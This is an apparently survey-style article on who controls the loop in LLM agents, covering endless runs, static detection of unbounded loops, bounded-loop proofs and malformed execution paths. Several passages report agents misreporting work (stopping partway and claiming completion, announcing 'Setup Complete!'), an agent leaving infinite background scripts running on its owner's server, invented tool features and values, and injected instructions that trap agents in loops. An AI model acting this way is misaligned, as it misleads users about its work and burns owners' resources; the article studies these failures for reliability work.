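# Model-authored control flow in LLM agents: endless runs, malformed execution paths and reliability

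## Control flow in an LLM agent, and who writes it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a computer program that uses such a model to carry out a task with several steps. The program describes the task to the model, performs the actions the model requests, such as opening a web page or running a test, and gives the model the results. Coding assistants and research assistants commonly work this way. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which step comes next, whether to repeat a step, and when the job is over. In most agents, the model makes these decisions during the task, and many agent failures start with them.

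### From one model call to a loop

The smallest piece of an agent is a single model call, in which the program sends the model a text, called the context, and receives a reply. The model stores nothing between calls, so the program has to resend any information about earlier steps that is needed for the next reply.

A tool call lets the model's reply affect the world. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes, and the model can answer with a structured request to use one. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

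Repeat that exchange and you have an agent loop, the cycle in which a program calls the model, carries out its tool request, and adds the result to the context for the next call. In outline:

```
context = task + descriptions of the tools
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply requests no tool: stop
    result = run(the requested tool)
    context = context + reply + result
```

The design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. At step $t$ the model has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is every observation and action so far, and its next action comes from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a probability distribution over actions. *ReAct* added the thought, a piece of text that changes only the context.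 For questions about Wikipedia the model had three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer.

Finishing is an action that the model may or may not produce, and nothing inside the loop forces it to. Yao and colleagues set a limit of seven steps on one benchmark and five on the other, and in one version of the system passed the question to a different method if the model had not answered by then. The limits probably prevented few correct answers, since only 0.84% of the runs with correct answers on the first benchmark and 1.33% on the second used every allowed step. They also noticed that the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted this as a reasoning error, a category that covered 47% of the failed runs they read on one benchmark. The category also includes ordinary bad reasoning, so the share of loops is unknown.

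The loop has changed little since. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of the "scaffold", the ordinary code around the model, in 13 open-source coding agents. In nine of them, the model selects the tools and steers the exploration. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares a small research prototype, Ark, with two widely used tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode. All three run a ReAct loop inside an ordinary `while` statement, and the model decides at every turn which tool runs next.

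### Eight web pages, two ways

Control flow is the order in which steps run. It has four parts: sequence (this step, then that one), branch (one step or another, depending on a condition), repetition, and stopping. A control decision is a single choice about what to run next or whether to stop. Orchestration is the part of a system that decides which model calls and tool calls run, and in what order.

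The parts are easy to see in a small task from *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which the system must fetch eight web pages, summarise each, and write a report.

When an agent loop summarises eight pages and writes a report on them, the first model call requests page 1. The second call has the text of page 1 in its context, so it can write a summary and request page 2. If all goes well, this continues until the ninth call, which summarises page 8, writes the report and requests no tool, so the loop ends. Each of the nine calls contains a control decision. The order of the pages, the repetition for each page and the decision to stop exist only as text that the model produced during the run.

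Now the same task as a program:

```
summaries = []
for url in urls:                  # eight addresses
    summaries.append(model("Summarise this page", fetch(url)))
report = model("Write a report from these summaries", summaries)
```

This also makes nine model calls, eight for the summaries and one for the report. None of them can affect what runs next, because the `for` statement goes through the list once, in order, and then ends.

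Qi and colleagues illustrate the typical errors of the agent loop with three examples, but give no frequencies. The model fetches page 1 again, leaves out page 5, or stops early. The program above cannot make any of these errors. It can still produce a bad summary of page 5, because a `for` loop guarantees only that a step happens, not how well the model does it. If page 5 is a login screen, the program will summarise the login screen, whereas a model in charge of the loop might notice the problem and look for another copy.

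That last possibility is the main argument for leaving control with the model. *IACT* (2025), a white paper on the architecture of an agent platform, makes an extreme version of this argument. It claims that "intelligence cannot be explicitly scheduled" and that hard-coded workflows break when a task departs from the expected path, so the model should decide which helper agents to create, when to call them and which tools to use. The eight-page task suits a program because anyone can write down the right path beforehand. If the task were instead to "follow whatever links look useful until you know enough", the `for` statement would have no list to go through, and deciding what counts as "enough" would take judgement. Qi and colleagues, who want programs to hold control wherever a task has a known structure, concede that exploratory tasks like this may go better with the model in charge.

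### Workflows and agents

The usual terms for the two designs come from Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang's *Building effective agents*, published by Anthropic in December 2024. They define workflows as systems in which "LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps.

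The field needed a distinction between workflows and agents. In *Building effective agents*, a note on the article of the same name, the developer Simon Willison complained that people who used the word "agent" mostly assumed that everyone else shared their definition. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), a paper on modelling debris flows, later used almost the same pair of definitions to choose a design. The result is a workflow in which the simulation runs as a fixed pipeline, and language models help only with preparing the input and processing the output.

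The two terms "workflow" and "agent" don't cover every case clearly, even in the original article. Its list of workflows includes one in which a central model decides what the steps are, by breaking the task into subtasks that no developer defined in advance and handing them to other models. In another, one model revises its writing until it satisfies a second model's criticism, so a model can decide when to stop. Product names have since blurred the line further. Temporal, whose software runs long-lived programs, publishes sample code called *Basic Agentic Loop with Claude and Tool Calling*. It defines a class named `AgentWorkflow`, which contains a `while True` loop whose continuation depends on whether the model has requested a tool. Since 2026 Anthropic has used the name "dynamic workflows" for programs that the model writes itself.

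One approach is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* defines agents as "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow" and describes levels of agency. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* distinguishes six levels by who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and which steps are available. A scale like this measures how much the model decides, but it is less helpful for describing when the model decides or what happens to the decision afterwards, both of which matter a great deal for failures.

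### Three questions, four arrangements

It is more useful to take a single control decision, such as "fetch page 5 next", and ask who wrote it, when, and what carries it out.

An instruction in a prompt becomes control flow only when something other than the model enforces it. Suppose a developer writes in the prompt, before the run, that the agent should fetch all eight pages in order and then write the report. The model reads this instruction at every turn and may or may not act on it. If the developer puts the same steps in a `for` statement, the language runtime executes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called skills, which are files of instructions for the model. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* states that when a skill is in use, "Claude, following the prompt" decides what runs next.

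With the three answers in hand, systems fall into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the control decisions | When | What carries them out | The eight-page task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses every step | The model | During the run, one at a time | A loop that obeys each request | The model picks each page and decides when to write the report |
| The model writes a plan or program | The model | After it has the task, before the planned steps run | A runtime or other executor | The model writes the `for` loop and the runtime executes it |
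| A developer's graph leaves some branches to the model | The developer writes the options and the model picks among them | Options before the run, picks during it | The code that runs the graph | Code fetches and summarises; the model answers "write the report" or "fetch more pages" |
| A developer's program calls the model only inside steps | The developer | Before the run | The language runtime | The program shown above |

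In the top two rows, the model's output determines the control decisions, and both are called model-authored control flow. The bottom row is a developer-defined workflow, in which a program or graph fixed before the run determines the control decisions and calls the model only within specified steps. The graph with open branches combines the two.

Dynamic workflows are the clearest example of a model-written program. Claude writes a JavaScript file for the task, and a separate runtime executes it, starting dozens or hundreds of subagents (other model instances with their own contexts). Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that this helps because, on long jobs in a single context, the model sometimes stops partway and reports the work as done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. A script can avoid this by looping over every item. Anthropic also lets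 the model write smaller programs that call a developer's tools directly, for instance to query sales records and pick out the top customers.

Qi and colleagues correctly object that a model's plan is still a sample from a probability distribution, and that a runtime will execute a wrong plan exactly as written. One of Anthropic's own sample scripts shows how this could happen. The script asks one subagent to list the files in a directory, then starts an audit for each file on the list. If the subagent misses a file, the loop runs without error and that file is never audited. But a model that writes a `for` loop to fetch eight pages has only one chance to get the next step wrong, while a model that fetches them turn by turn has nine. A person can also read the loop before anything runs.

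The CodeAct approach, which Qi and colleagues discuss, doesn't belong in that row, even though each of the model's actions is a piece of code instead of a tool request. The steps are bigger, but the model still chooses each one after it gets the result of the previous step.

Prometheus, one of the agents that Rombaut examined, uses the mixed arrangement. Its developers defined a graph of stages. The model picks the tools within a stage, but conditions in code control the move from one stage to the next. One such condition depends on a field that records whether the system has reproduced the bug. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system with two modes for decisions like insurance appeals. In one, the operator declares the order of steps. In the other, the model works out an order from nine permitted kinds of step, and the system can hold a case for human review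 whatever order the model chose.

Agentless, also in Rombaut's sample, is the purest example of control flow written by developers. It runs ten scripts in a fixed order that pass files to one another, and a later script cannot return to an earlier one. In the design by Qi and colleagues, the program also determines the execution path. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), developers write the branches instead of having the model choose its next action.

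### Hard cases

Even when a developer writes an agent's loop, the model controls when it ends if the loop's condition depends on the model's latest output. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other software, works this way by default. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call, and the maximum number of turns and maximum cost both default to "No limit". One can check for this kind of control by imagining a different reply from the model and seeing what would follow. In this loop, a different reply could call any tool with any arguments, or end the run.

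The syntax of a loop doesn't show who controls it, so Rombaut treats syntax and control separately. Most of the 13 agents use a `while` loop, one calls itself recursively, one compiles a graph, and one passes control messages as exceptions. Aider, a coding assistant, also uses a `while` loop, but its model has no callable tools, and the user picks the files.

A loop with a turn limit of 30 can stop in two ways: the model decides it has finished, or the run reaches the limit set by the developer. The limit is a bound, meaning a cap on turns, retries, time or spending that stops a run whatever the model outputs. Anthropic labels the result `success` when the model finished by itself and `error_max_turns` when the limit stopped it. A bound can interrupt useful work. In the documentation's example, the model runs some failing tests, reads two files, makes a fix and runs the tests again, and a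 limit of two turns would have stopped it just before the fix. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) proposes a more elaborate control, an outer loop in which a person specifies the trigger, the goal, the check on the result and the stopping rule, while the model's own loop runs unchanged inside it.

When a program automatically retries after unparseable output, the developer has chosen the retry, not the model. Suppose the program asks for a summary in a fixed data format, the model returns something that does not fit, and the program asks again. The model's output triggers the retry, but any other reply that failed validation would have led to the same next step, which the developer coded before the run. In a dynamic workflow, Anthropic allows five such attempts by default, after which the call fails with an error. A developer who forgets to limit the retries can create an endless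 loop even though the model never decides to continue. If the model instead read an error message and decided to try the tool again, the retry would be the model's choice.

The third case is a workflow that the model writes and a person approves before use. Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and offer to run the script, display it in full, or cancel. The model is still the author, and a list of phases contains much less detail than the script. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the user is asked for confirmation the first time a workflow triggers, but Anthropic's fuller documentation says that some permission modes skip the prompt and that runs without an interactive user never show it.

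The control flow of that first run is therefore model-authored, whether or not someone signed off on the script. If the script is saved, the runtime executes it unchanged on the next run. It is then a developer-defined workflow that a model drafted, provided someone has read it carefully and taken responsibility for it. *Blueprint First, Model Second* plans for this from the start by having the model draft a skeleton from a plain-language description, which the user then refines.

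### Two separate faults

An execution path is the sequence of steps that a run takes. Two different things can be wrong with it.

Non-termination means that a run never reaches a stopping condition. A malformed path breaks a rule about which steps must occur, in what order, or with what kind of arguments. For the eight pages, the rules might require the agent to fetch every page exactly once, summarise each page after fetching it, and write the report only when all eight summaries exist, but allow it to revise the report. A run can have either fault, both, or neither.

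| | Well formed | Malformed |
|---|---|---|
| **The run ends** | The model fetches and summarises all eight pages, writes the report and stops | The model skips page 5, writes the report from seven summaries and stops |
| **The run does not end** | After eight summaries and a report, the model revises the report again and again, and never stops | The model fetches page 1 over and over and never reaches page 2 |

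For a run that does not end, "well formed" can only mean that no step so far has broken a rule. An agent that keeps revising its work forever meets this definition because each revision is permitted, so checking the steps one by one would reveal no violation.

Malformed runs that end are the easiest to miss because they look finished. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* documents an extreme case in which the model sometimes returns an empty reply after a tool result and marks its turn as complete, so the loop exits normally with no report. Broken rules about tool arguments can be just as easy to miss. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the starting directory. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped.

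An execution path is malformed only if it breaks a stated rule. If no rule requires a summary of each page, the run that skipped page 5 is not malformed. A well-formed path can still lead to a wrong answer. For example, the model could visit all eight pages in order and misreport every one.

Non-termination poses a separate difficulty because nobody ever observes an endless run, only one that hit a bound or that someone killed. A bound moves the run from the lower row of the table to the upper one and leaves it in whatever state it had reached. If the model that keeps fetching page 1 is limited to 30 turns, the run will end on time, but it will have fetched page 1 thirty times and produced no report.

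## Runs that do not end

An ordinary agent loop ends on the first turn, $T$, in which the model replies without requesting a tool. A run never ends if $T$ is infinite and the number of turns has no bound. With a bound of $B$ turns, the run ends at turn $T$ or turn $B$, whichever comes first. If an unbounded run is still going after 1,000 turns, this shows only that $T$ is greater than 1,000.

### Long, stuck and endless

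Long runs can work as intended. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that finished a video game requiring them to pursue one goal for more than a day. The researchers could have stopped the run at any time but had no reason to.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, also spent more than a day on one task without success. The task was to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service. Railway does not support this, but Devin tried one approach after another and made up features that Railway does not have. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent lacked a halting condition and drained its budgets, but the original account mentions neither a missing halting condition nor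 drained budgets.

In another of their 20 tasks, Devin kept trying to parse the HTML of Google Scholar pages until it "got stuck and went to sleep". So a run can repeat itself without making progress and still stop.

A run can also fail to end when the agents are not simply repeating themselves. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord, and tried four times to draw them into a loop. In the last attempt, a user told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days, until the agents' owner stepped in. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a reusable skill. This was progress in a sense, but the instruction had no finishing point.

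An outside observer can easily misjudge whether a run is endless. The researchers designed the experiment after an earlier scare, in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other without end and the owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The standard way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that goes down on every pass and cannot fall below zero. In the program that fetches eight web pages, that number is the count of addresses left on the list. An agent loop has no such number, because the model may get closer to an answer on each turn but the code doesn't require it to. A turn limit adds one, because the count of turns left goes down whatever the model does.

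### Why the model's own exit is not a bound

The model can end a run by requesting no tool, but nothing forces it to. The risk of an endless run depends on how likely the model is to stop and how that likelihood changes as the run gets longer.

Let $q_t$ be the chance that the model stops on turn $t$, given that the run has lasted that long. The chance that the run is still going after $n$ turns is

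$$S_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - q_t).$$

If the chance is the same on every turn, $q_t = q$, this becomes $(1-q)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows for any $q$ above zero. The run is therefore certain to end, after $1/q$ turns on average. When $q$ is 5%, the average is 20 turns, and about 0.6% of runs are still going after 100 turns. A service that starts 10,000 runs a day would have about 59 such long runs daily, even though every run eventually ends.

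A constant chance is a strong assumption, because the context changes on every turn. After 50 failed attempts, the context consists mostly of failed attempts, and language models tend to continue the patterns they are given. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier research in which models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time fell into self-reinforcing loops, though newer models have largely shed the simplest kind. If the chance of stopping falls quickly enough, some runs never stop. Take $q_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, which is 25% on the first turn, 11% on the second and 6% on the third. Then

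$$S_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{t\,(t+2)}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

because neighbouring factors cancel. As $n$ grows, this approaches one half. Half of all runs never end, even though the model could stop on any turn.

Testing would give a developer little warning of runs that do not end. Ten in eleven of the runs that end do so within the first ten turns, so short runs look normal. A run still going after turn ten has a 1 in 12 chance of ever stopping.

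In an intermediate case, a run is certain to end but its average length is infinite. For example, if $q_t = 1/(t+1)$, then $S_n = 1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero, but rare, very long runs make the average infinite. In general, when every $q_t$ is below 1, the run is certain to end exactly when the sum of the $q_t$ is infinite.

These formulas are illustrations. A real agent's $q_t$ depends on the model, the task and whatever the tools return. Relying on the model's exit is therefore a problem, because a developer cannot tell from the code alone whether $q_t$ stays above some fixed minimum.

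### What the extra turns cost

An agent loop usually sends the whole history again on every turn. If each turn adds $k$ tokens, turn $t$ sends $kt$ tokens, and $n$ turns send

$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens altogether. With 2,000 tokens per turn, a run of 100 turns produces a history of 200,000 tokens but pays for 10.1 million tokens of input. A run of 200 turns pays for 40.2 million. Twice as many turns cost about four times as much.

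Prompt caching makes this much cheaper. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its computation for that part. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this can cut the price of the reused input to about a tenth. In the 100-turn example, 9.9 million of the 10.1 million tokens are repeats, so at that rate the bill falls to the price of 1.19 million uncached tokens. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured the effect in 500 agent sessions and found significant savings on all four models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

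Caching doesn't change how the cost grows. At 200 turns, the discounted bill is equivalent to 4.38 million tokens, still nearly four times the bill for 100 turns. Caching also requires an exact match, so if an agent edits an early part of its history, everything after the edit is billed at full price.

A growing history will eventually exceed the model's context window, the longest text it can take in. If the next call then fails and the program exits, the context window has unintentionally limited the length of the run. Many agents avoid this failure by summarising or deleting older messages, which also removes the limit. If the summary leaves out the failed attempts, the model may well repeat them.

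The length of a run in days is a poor guide to its price. The nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* had used only about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote it up. By contrast, a widely repeated story, which Chen and colleagues also use as their main example, describes a bill of 47,000 dollars. In the version summarised in ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), two agents asked each other for clarification for 11 days before anyone noticed. The story comes from GetOnStack, a company that was promoting a product to prevent such failures, and the four weekly costs in the summary add up to only 25,658 dollars. Such a bill is possible, but the story is poor evidence that one occurred.

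### Searching code for loops without a bound

One can check whether a program permits an endless run, although nobody can observe one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that does this by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", which the paper defines as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or actions that add to stored data, without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is a chain of steps whose output leads back to an earlier step. Every agent has one, so a loop alone is not a fault.

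One of their examples comes from bisheng, an open-source project. Its wrapper for models from the company Moonshot contains this loop, simplified here:

```
 1  finish_reason = None
 2  while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
 3      reply = model(messages)
 4      finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
 5      for call in reply.tool_calls:
 6          if call.name == "web_search":
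 7              messages.append(reply)
 8              messages.append(call.arguments)
 9          else:
10              break
11  return reply
```

Line 1 ensures that the loop runs at least once. Line 2 repeats it as long as the last reply ended in a tool request or gave no reason for ending. Line 3 calls the model, which costs money. Line 4 takes a value from the model's reply for line 2 to test next, so the model's output determines whether the loop runs again. When the model requests a web search, lines 7 and 8 add its reply and the search arguments to the history, which makes the next call longer.

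The `break` on line 10 exits only the inner `for` loop. If the first tool the model requests is not a web search, the program adds nothing to the history, returns to line 2 and sends the model the same messages again. A model that always gives the same response to the same input will repeat that request forever.

The code doesn't count passes through the loop or check the time. A turn limit elsewhere in the agent might not help, because the loop is inside the wrapper. An outer program that counts calls to the wrapper would record one turn however many times line 3 runs.

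IAL-Scan has to recognise such loops in many forms. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs, a developer can create a cycle by connecting two nodes, without writing `while`. The tool therefore begins by translating each project into a common list of facts about where the program repeats something, calls a model or tool, adds to stored data, or might stop. It supports eight frameworks and accounts for the fact, for instance, that registering a tool in one place lets the framework call it from another.

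The tool builds a graph from these facts. Its nodes are loop conditions, costly calls, growing data and the functions or agents that contain them, and its edges show which nodes can lead to which others. The tool then looks for cycles, which are groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It ignores exits at this stage because a cycle with an exit may still not stop. It also discards cycles that are usually harmless, such as code that reads a list page by page.

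For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether it continues: a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. It then tests bound coverage, meaning whether a bound applies to the path that repeats. For example, the eight-page agent might allow three attempts to fetch each page, while a second model reviews the report and can send the agent back to the beginning. The three-attempt limit works as intended but does not cover this outer cycle, which could repeat indefinitely. Searching the code for "max attempts" would find the limit but would not show that the outer cycle is unbounded.

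The bisheng loop fails the test. IAL-Scan finds the model call, the growing history and the exit on line 2, but does not count the exit as a bound because the exit depends on the model's reply.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, with 33 million lines of code. The static analysis flagged 340 cycles in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then filtered out the cycles it classified as harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers independently read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six reports were false alarms because the cycles had bounds in a form the tool could not trace, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations.

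| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation among agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a workflow without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from an evaluator, a delegated task or a nested run | 5 | 4 |

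All 68 failures lacked a strong bound, which is nearly true by definition. The other causes are more informative, and a failure can have several. In 28 failures, a tool's result controlled the retries. In 26, the model's output controlled whether the loop ended, and in 23, the loop had no exit.

Some of these endless runs come from loops that developers wrote, not from model-authored control flow. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and, if it cannot parse the answer, discards the error and asks again. Similarly, when the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty reply, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. In both programs, bad model output triggers the retries, which can continue forever because the developers' code does not limit them.

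The tool's precision of 91.9% depends heavily on the language model that filters its results. Without the filter, 272 of the 340 flagged cycles would have been false alarms. Three runs of the filter on the same input kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures. Hou and colleagues also compared IAL-Scan with a coding agent, Codex, which found 50 of the 68 failures, and with GPT-5.5 reading one file at a time, which found 23. This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 are the failures it had already found. The other two found seven real failures that IAL-Scan missed.

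The tool reads only Python and eight frameworks, and nobody checked by hand the thousands of projects where it flagged nothing, so 47 out of 6,549 (0.7%) is not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that can run forever. Its findings are also possible failures identified by reading code, not failures observed in actual runs. An unbounded loop may never cause trouble if the model stops nine times out of ten on each pass.

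IAL-Scan also cannot detect whether a loop is making progress. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude runs that fail to progress for semantic reasons, such as when a model keeps rewording a report without improving it. An agent that fetches page 1 thirty times and then hits a 30-turn limit would pass the check, because the limit bounds the loop.

### A proof that a bounded loop ends

IAL-Scan looks for missing bounds, but one can also design a language in which every loop has to have one. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, does this with a typed lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which every program consists of functions, and each function has a declared type of input and output. Model calls and tools are functions from text to text. An agent loop becomes a "bounded fixpoint", written $\mathrm{fix}_n$, which follows two rules:

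$$\mathrm{fix}_0\; e\; v \to v$$

$$\mathrm{fix}_n\; e\; v \to e\,(\lambda x.\,\mathrm{fix}_{n-1}\; e\; x)\; v \qquad (n > 0)$$

Here $e$ is the body of the loop, which does the work of a single turn, and $v$ is the current state, such as the conversation so far. The second rule runs the body and passes it a copy of the loop with one fewer turn left, which the body can call to take another turn. When the number of turns left reaches zero, the first rule returns the current state.

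A short induction proves that such a loop ends. A loop with zero turns ends at once. If a loop with $n-1$ turns always ends, so does a loop with $n$ turns, because it runs its body once and can then only call the smaller loop. The proof does not depend on what the model writes. Liu checked it, along with the rest of the core theory, in the proof assistant Coq.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, every model call and tool call must return, so a limit of 20 turns does not help if a tool hangs on turn three. Second, the body must call the loop at most once per turn, as an ordinary agent does. If the body called the loop twice per turn, the run would still end, but a limit of 20 could allow over a million turns.

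Liu also derives a limit on cost, which is the number of turns multiplied by the price of the most expensive call. At one cent per call, 20 turns cost at most 20 cents, excluding the price of tools. Liu's later tests allow for one model call and one tool call per turn, which doubles the number of calls. The limit is valid, but the history grows, so the last call is the most expensive. A developer who multiplies the price of a typical early call by 20 will underestimate the bill.

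In this calculus, a run can stop in two ways. It ends cleanly when the model selects a tool called `terminate`, which returns the state unchanged and does not call the loop again. It ends in what Liu calls forced truncation when the number of remaining turns reaches zero while the model is still requesting more work. An agent without a `terminate` tool or an equivalent will use up all its turns on every run, even if it had the answer on the second turn.

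Liu turned the theory into a checker for agents' configuration files and ran it on 835 of them from GitHub. Of these, 483 had no `terminate` tool. For 300 of the 483, the framework handles stopping in its own code. Another 95 had a limit on iterations but no clean way to stop. The remaining 88, which are the ones at risk of looping forever, had no stopping mechanism that the checker could find.

The paper's headline figure is far larger, with 94.1% of the configurations described as "structurally incomplete", but this mostly reflects how developers divide code and configuration between files. Many keep the prompt, the tools or the choice of model in Python code, so a checker that reads only configuration files misses them. When Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, 23 were false alarms for this reason. Liu estimates that under 5% of the 88 are false alarms. Even so, more than half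 of the 835 files come from one framework, CrewAI, and 88 out of 835 is no better an estimate of prevalence than 47 out of 6,549.

### How other people can prolong a run

Anyone whose text reaches the model can affect when the agent stops. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the agent's code or settings and can only do what ordinary users do, such as ask questions, submit documents or file tickets. If the model's output or a tool's result determines whether the loop continues, such input may be enough to keep it running.

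The owner pays for every turn that follows the attacker's single request. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 failures could increase the owner's bill, and that 65 could tie up the model service, making other users wait. In 19 cases the loop could fill the context window, and in five it could use up the agent's allowance of requests to an outside service. *Agents of Chaos* also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that instructions hidden in an agent's input could produce endless loops of actions with a success rate above 80%.

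The nine-day exchange shows that starting an endless run can take little skill. Someone who did not own the agents started it with a plain request that exploited no bug. The request described a task with no end, and both agents followed it without questioning that.

A customer who uploads a damaged file may unintentionally trigger the same endless retry as an attacker. Detecting malicious requests is therefore a poor substitute for a bound on the run, which applies whatever the cause of its length.

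### Does a turn limit solve the problem?

One could object that endless runs are a minor problem, because a single line of code that limits the number of turns would prevent them.

A limit that covers the whole loop largely solves the problem of cost, because it caps the number of turns and Liu's proof shows that the model can't bypass it. But the limit stops an endless run without completing its task, and the developer still has to choose how many turns to allow.

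Suppose again that the model has a 5% chance of stopping on each turn and that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The choice then looks like this:

| Turn limit | Runs cut off before the model would have stopped | Input tokens for a run that reaches the limit, before any caching discount |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 0.93 million |
| 60 | 4.6% | 3.66 million |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10.1 million |

Under this assumption, a generous limit is useful because nearly every run finishes if it gets enough turns. Under the other assumption, where the chance of stopping is $1/(t+1)^2$, raising the limit from 10 turns to 100 lets only four more runs in every hundred finish, and each run that still reaches the limit costs about 90 times as much as before. A developer who doesn't know which assumption applies can't tell whether a higher limit would let many more runs finish or mostly add spending on useless turns.

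A turn counter does not measure progress, so it cannot distinguish the Minecraft agents from Devin's hopeless deployment. A one-day limit would have saved money on the deployment, but it would also have interrupted the Minecraft agents. Devin's users needed an early reply that Railway could not do what they had asked, and no limit can produce that.

Limits also fail when the program never reaches them. Chen and colleagues found two projects in which a loop could run forever despite a limit. In one, the failure counter kept resetting, and in the other, the code that checked the step count could never run.

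Even a limit that works stops only the loop it covers. In another attempt in *Agents of Chaos*, a user asked an agent to update a file and keep checking whether it had gone stale. Instead of looping itself, the agent started two background scripts, reported "Setup Complete!" and ended its turn. Both scripts were infinite loops, and they kept running on the owner's server after the agent had finished. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

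## Paths that skip, repeat or misorder steps

A bound ensures that a run ends, but the agent may still have missed a page or written the report too early. Calling such a path malformed requires a specification of which paths are acceptable.

A specification is a set $A$ of allowed sequences of steps, and a path is malformed if it is not in $A$. In practice, people define $A$ by writing rules, and it contains every sequence that satisfies them all. Suppose again that the agent must fetch each of the eight pages once and summarise it once at some later point, and that a single report comes last. These rules allow $16!/2^8$ sequences, or about 82 billion, since the fetches and summaries can come in any order that puts each page's fetch before its summary. If the developer also requires the agent to go through the list in order and summarise each page before fetching the next, only one sequence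 remains. A run that starts with page 5 is then malformed, even if it satisfies the original rules.

A well-formed path can still end in a wrong answer, so *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scored paths and answers separately. It tested seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) on written procedures that required 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 out of 1 for following the procedures but got 43% of the answers right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed them less closely, scoring 0.74, but got 94% of the answers right.

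### Six faults in the eight-page task

In the traces below, F3 means "fetch page 3", S3 means "summarise page 3" and R means "write the report".

| Fault | Trace | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | F1 S1 … F4 S4 F6 S6 F7 S7 F8 S8 R | The agent never fetches page 5 |
| Repeated step | F1 S1 F1 S1 F2 S2 … F8 S8 R | The agent fetches and summarises page 1 twice |
| Wrong order | F1 S1 … F7 S7 R F8 S8 | The agent writes the report before it has page 8 |
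| Tool that does not exist | F1 S1 F2 S2 `open_tab(3)` … | The developer supplied no tool called `open_tab` |
| Argument of the wrong type | F1 S1 F2 S2 `fetch([3, 4])` … | `fetch` takes one address, not a list |
| Stopping early | F1 S1 F2 S2 F3 S3, stop | Five pages and the report are missing |

Invented tools and wrong argument types are usually the easiest faults to notice, because the program that carries out the model's requests can reject the call and return an error message. The model can then try again. The number of error messages varies greatly between models. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on payment-company tasks, counted 101.6 per run for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 2.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Most of the small model's errors came from trying to query resources it could not access.

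An argument can also have the right type but a made-up value, which a type check won't catch. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which users left out information that a tool needed. The models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the real one.

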